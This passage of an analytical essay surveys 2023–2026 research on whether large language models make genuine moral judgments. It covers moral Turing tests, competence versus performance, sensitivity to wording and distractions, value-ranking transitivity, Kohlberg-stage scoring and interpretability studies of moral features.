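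The participants thought GPT-4's answers were more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the student's, and agreed with them more. They saw no reliable difference in compassion or bias. The preference was consistent but not large. The median score for overall quality was −1.4, on a scale from −10 (favouring GPT-4 on all ten acts) to +10 (always favouring the student), which was enough for GPT-4 to pass the comparative test. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of the participants identified the computer's answer more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test. Most of them said that word choice and length had differed.

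Neither result is much evidence about moral judgment. People can recognize a machine by its long sentences without finding fault with its morals. And a model could assemble a good paragraph about armed robbery from the many already in print, particularly when nobody may ask it a follow-up question.

The experiment didn't use Turiel's task, although half of the acts were conventional. The researchers didn't ask GPT-4 whether the T-shirt would have been fine if the family had allowed it, or at a funeral in another country. They also chose the student answers partly for giving a moral reason, even for the conventional acts. The other experiments on models discussed here didn't ask Turiel's questions either. Running the interview would be easy, but a model trained on descriptions of it might give the textbook answers without drawing the distinction itself. A tester would therefore need to invent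 new acts and conventions.

### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed a more demanding standard. They distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, the ability to produce such answers because of the morally relevant considerations. Suppose two models both advise a man not to lie to his wife. One does so because he would be deceiving her about their savings, and the other because people who write about lying to a wife usually disapprove. Their advice may differ if he later asks about keeping her surprise party secret.

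Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence, including what they call the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable reasoning behind it. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where co-author Joshua May teaches, they propose using new questions because models have been trained on the published tests. The questions should be written so that a model guessing at the expected answer will get it wrong. One example in the paper involves artificial insemination and a father who is also the child's half-brother, which could happen if a man donated sperm so that his infertile son could raise a child. A model that had learned to condemn whatever resembles incest might condemn the donation, even though no relatives had sex.

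Testers should also ask each question in several formats. In one case the paper mentions, models gave different and even opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether they chose from a list or replied briefly in their own words.

Moral multidimensionality is another obstacle. Many considerations can bear on a case, and they matter in different ways in different contexts, as the surprise party shows. The researchers would therefore vary the facts of each case and check whether the verdict changes only when it should. Some of these facts should make no difference, such as whether the man lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. The last obstacle is pluralism. Moral norms differ among cultures and areas of life, so testers often have no single correct answer to score against. Haas and colleagues think testing may need a global effort to write evaluations for particular cultures.

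Moral competence in this sense requires more than the capacity for moral judgment, because the answers also have to be appropriate. A slaveholder who thinks it wrong to help a runaway is making a moral judgment, but he would fail the test. Pluralism makes it hard to decide which answers are appropriate, but a tester who only wants to know whether a judgment is moral doesn't have to decide. The requirement that verdicts depend on relevant facts is more useful to her, because it distinguished Ben from Daniel when their sister left her diary on the table.

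A model could meet that demand without judging for itself. The anthropologist also changes her classification of an act when the relevant facts change, because she knows what the islanders care about. The proposed tests should expose a model that merely matches phrases, but it isn't clear that they would expose one that uses all the relevant facts to work out what people would call wrong.

May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. He and his colleagues would need results from tests like these to show that he is right about current systems, and the results so far are mixed.

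### Finding what is relevant

In many tests, the model doesn't have to work out what matters morally. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers and found that the vast majority used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant facts. For example, a story that begins "Tom stole his neighbour's medicine" already classifies what Tom did as theft.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this helps. In their first experiment, six models and a group of ordinary people read twelve published scenarios, listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what further information would help. Then 590 other people, who were not experts, compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on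 four. Its advantage in finding relevant features corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons with a human answer.

In the second experiment, the researchers used twelve unpublished scenarios that had less morally loaded language and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Three of the models now did significantly worse than ordinary people at finding the relevant facts. The weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would be expected to win about 41% of comparisons. GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ reliably from people, and no model was reliably worse than people at giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

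The reversal suggests that some models had relied on something about the published scenarios, but it doesn't show what. The new scenarios contained more irrelevant details, and the models couldn't answer them from memory. Either difference could explain the drop. The raters also did not prefer professional moral philosophers' answers to those of ordinary people. Perhaps the philosophers have no special skill at this task, or perhaps the raters couldn't recognize it. If the raters couldn't recognize it, the models' scores are harder to interpret too.

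Companies have since replaced all six models, and several of the same researchers view later ones more favourably. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, gave eight newer models 1,000 cases, with and without distractions. The distractions were short emotional stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation. Each model listed the morally relevant features both times, and a program scored how similar in meaning the two lists were. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about.

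As Kilov and colleagues say, such stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, because a model that listed "harm, fairness and honesty" for every case would be perfectly stable. Their comparison with unrelated cases also sets a fairly low standard, since a model could leave out the most important fact, repeat the rest, and still score far above that standard. A model can also list the same features twice but reach different verdicts. This may be why Shaw and colleagues, who devised the test with emotional stories, found that the stories could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%.

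### Whether low scores reflect the format

Some poor results may come from the way researchers asked the questions. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) introduces a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should cover. The paper claims that language models do not fundamentally understand the values people project onto them. Leading models covered only about 60 to 75% of the philosophers' points. But a thoughtful person who was asked for advice and had not seen the checklist might also leave out a third of the points.

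Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write a checklist for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the models covered much more of the philosophers' content this way.

| Model | Covered in an ordinary answer | Covered in a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
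| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' checklists broke the benchmark's rule that the points should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average. So the low scores were partly a product of the checklists and are poor evidence that the models couldn't identify what mattered.

The high scores are not very strong evidence that they could. Mistral 7B is a small, early model, yet its checklists covered more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. But it may also be easy to cover most of a philosopher's points by listing the usual considerations about harm, honesty and consent. If nearly every model can do that, a high score doesn't distinguish models that understand the dilemma from those that don't. The gap between the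 two columns is also interesting, because people making moral judgments usually have to notice a consideration without anyone asking them for a list.

The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues more informally that anyone who asks a current model about a personal dilemma or a public policy question will almost certainly get a more sensible answer than most people would give. This is hard to deny of the best models, but it concerns what Haas and colleagues call performance, rather than competence.

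### Answers that change with the wording

A model that responds to the morally relevant facts should act the same way when only the wording changes. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models in charge of simulated tasks. In one, a model answers customers' questions for a financial service. A customer wants to know how the company uses his data, but the company prefers that the model send a link to its privacy policy. In another, a model must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly woman on a tight budget. The researchers paraphrased each situation five ways, varied how much was at stake, and ran each version 100 times.

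Eight of the nine models changed their rate of acting by more than 50 percentage points on at least one task when only the wording changed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the largest change was 99 points. When a model nearly always acts under one wording and hardly ever under another, the wording seems to have determined its choice. Libert and colleagues had chosen dilemmas in which either choice was defensible, and a phrase might also sway a person who was torn, but that person should waver under both wordings rather than choose consistently under each.

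The same experiment also gives evidence that the models respond to facts that do matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost a trivial fee, but only 2% of the time when it cost half the woman's monthly pension. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and task, the choices either stayed much the same or moved fairly steadily in one direction as the stakes rose. The experiment recorded the models' choices, which may differ from what they would have called right. Tassy and colleagues found such a difference between judgment and choice in students.

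Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for another kind of instability. If someone thinks disloyalty is worse than cheating, and cheating is worse than desecrating a shrine, they should think disloyalty is worse than desecrating a shrine. Preferences with this property are transitive, and without it the wrongs can't be ranked from worst to least bad. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Gemini and Grok, each compared pairs of wrongs in twelve sets.

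A single ranking fitted the model's choices in 36 of the 60 sets when the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least half the time, but in only 8 sets when it had to do so nine times out of ten. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, Grok treated physical harm as the worst wrong under one order and as almost the least bad under the other. Averaging over all the sets hid these inconsistencies and made four of the five models seem to have neat, similar rankings with physical harm at the top.

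The researchers read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word and did not let it reason beforehand, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer. People are inconsistent too, and Wasson and colleagues note that the order of options can reverse human moral choices. They treat transitivity as necessary for weighing moral values, which is plausible, but it isn't necessary for moral judgment. Someone who judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A has still made three moral judgments, though they are inconsistent. Transitivity isn't sufficient either, as the researchers point out. A program that always called the alphabetically earlier wrong worse would be transitive.

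### Fine words and coaching

Another reason for doubt is that models give answers that sound more morally advanced than most people's. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers to six well-known dilemmas from 13 models, and had other models classify them by Kohlberg's stages. The classifiers placed 86% of the answers in the two highest stages, where people appeal to abstract principles and universal rights, compared with only about 20% of human answers. Small models scored nearly as high as large ones, and each model sounded much the same from one dilemma to the next. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has given the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it.

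The name is apt if the models only have moral language, but their high scores don't show that. A professor of ethics would also appeal to principles in answering all six dilemmas. A system that learns by reading philosophy might not have to reach such principles slowly, as children do. If anything, the results show that we can learn little from applying Kohlberg's stages, which psychologists developed for people, to a subject that has read about them.

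Kasat and colleagues' better evidence is that some models, such as Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. If a model's stated principle doesn't lead to its choice, the principle probably isn't why the model made that choice. But in most models, reasons and choices broadly aligned. And Kohlberg classified people's reasons, not their choices, because someone at almost any stage can decide for or against stealing the drug.

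Developers can also train a model for a particular test, and a higher score then means little unless the model also does better elsewhere. Even improvement elsewhere would not be conclusive. For example, a model trained to advise people about their dilemmas might start to behave better itself only because it had become more cautious in general.

### Looking inside the model

If behaviour does not settle the question, researchers can look for parts of a model that deal with morality. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) point out in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that such a search can easily mislead. For example, a component that affects how a model completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" might respond to the moral content, to any judgment of conduct (including a judgment that something is rude or unwise), or to the word "morally".

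To separate these possibilities, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in a few words. In one moral pair, somebody either comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs differ in prudence, etiquette, beauty or the quality of evidence, and some only describe things. Five people who didn't know the purpose rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They then studied 14 fairly small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They mainly copied the output of one component while the model read one phrase, inserted it while the model read the other, and measured how much the answer changed.

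In every model, the components that affected moral answers also affected answers about other norms. With the word "morally" in the prompt, these components accounted for the same share of the effect in moral pairs as in pairs about other norms, a ratio of 1.00. Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. The same components also had an effect when something good or bad happened to a person and nobody's conduct was in question. Earlier steps had picked out another kind of component because it separated moral from neutral prompts, but it responded mostly to the word "morally". Without these controls, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model had components specific to morality.

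This result resembles Sackris's argument that the brain has no special area for moral judgment, and the reply is similar. A model can use the same machinery to evaluate theft and bad manners and still distinguish them, as these models did. After a few examples, they identified the standard at issue, such as morality or etiquette, for 81 to 92% of the prompts. The researchers also removed the internal signal for morality from eight models. In seven of them, moral verdicts weakened by 2 to 11%, and other verdicts weakened less or not at all. So the models represented the difference between a moral wrong and a breach of manners, and the difference had a small effect on their verdicts.

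This is the closest of these studies to Turiel's subject, and it gives some support to the view that a model's "wrong" can have specifically moral content. It doesn't show whether the model holds the verdict as its own, because the anthropologist can also distinguish taboos from table manners. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the leading models, which may work differently.

### Whether anything is missing

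Some philosophers think users and regulators don't need to settle whether a model makes moral judgments. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) proposes ten criteria for models in morally important roles, including agreement with widely accepted principles, sensitivity to context, openness to correction, and the ability to give people a satisfactory justification. He imagines a driverless public bus that faces moral problems on its route. If the bus reliably does what a decent driver would do and accepts correction, he thinks it may carry passengers whether or not it understands anything.

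Brophy assumes that models only simulate moral agency and have no genuine moral understanding, so he does not mean his criteria to be sufficient for moral judgment. He disagrees with Haas and colleagues about how to establish reliability. They hold that evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale. They seem right about untested situations. A self-driving bus that has learned the right responses to a thousand familiar problems may do badly on the next one unless it responds to whatever made those responses right.

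Mark Pock, Andre Ye and Jared Moore defend the opposite view of understanding in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* (2023). They argue that a concept such as fairness consists in its connections with other things, including impartiality, effort and reward. Children learn these connections from their society, and models learn them from text. On this view, a model grasps morality "in concept" before its developers train it to behave well.

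Their argument helps to explain how a model can apply "unfair" to new cases and draw the right inferences. But a model that has only been pretrained has learned from people with opposing moral views, so it will continue an abolitionist's speech by condemning slavery and a slaveholder's letter by defending it. It may grasp the concept that both men use, but neither verdict is the model's own. Later training gives the model a more stable point of view, and signs of endorsement then become relevant, such as whether it keeps a verdict under pressure and revises it for good reasons. The experiments with paraphrases suggest that in some situations models still have no settled view to endorse.

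A model that calls an act wrong may mean only that people would call it wrong, which is Hare's inverted-commas reading. Models first learn by predicting what people will write, which lends this reading some appeal, but how someone learned a word doesn't settle what they mean by it. A woman whose parents praised her as a child for repeating their opinions doesn't mean "my parents condemn this" when she condemns something. A tester could tell a model that a survey had found overwhelming approval of some cruel practice, and see whether it withdrew its objection. If the model kept its objection for reasons to do with the victims, it would be hard to interpret as merely reporting opinion, though it might have learned that people admire such firmness.

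An internalist can accept all this and still say that the model doesn't care. If moral judgment requires some motivation, whether the model makes moral judgments depends on what counts as motivation in a machine. In the experiment by Libert and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always told the customer how the company would use his data, even after he said he would rather read the policy online. This is a strong tendency to act, and an internalist who means no more than that by motivation should accept that the model had some. An internalist who means wanting or caring will reply that such a tendency isn't enough, since a thermostat has one too. A communal internalist must instead decide whether a model belongs to the society whose words it learned.

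Language models may also weaken the argument that moral judgment requires emotion. The two patients whose brain damage dated from infancy gave some evidence that people need emotion to acquire moral concepts. But if language models feel nothing, they show that a system can learn to reason about dilemmas far better than those patients without ever having felt anything. People who think moral judgment requires a history of feeling could then no longer argue that nobody can learn to talk this way without one. They could reply that models learned from people who had feelings, but they would also have to explain why each judge needs feelings of their own.
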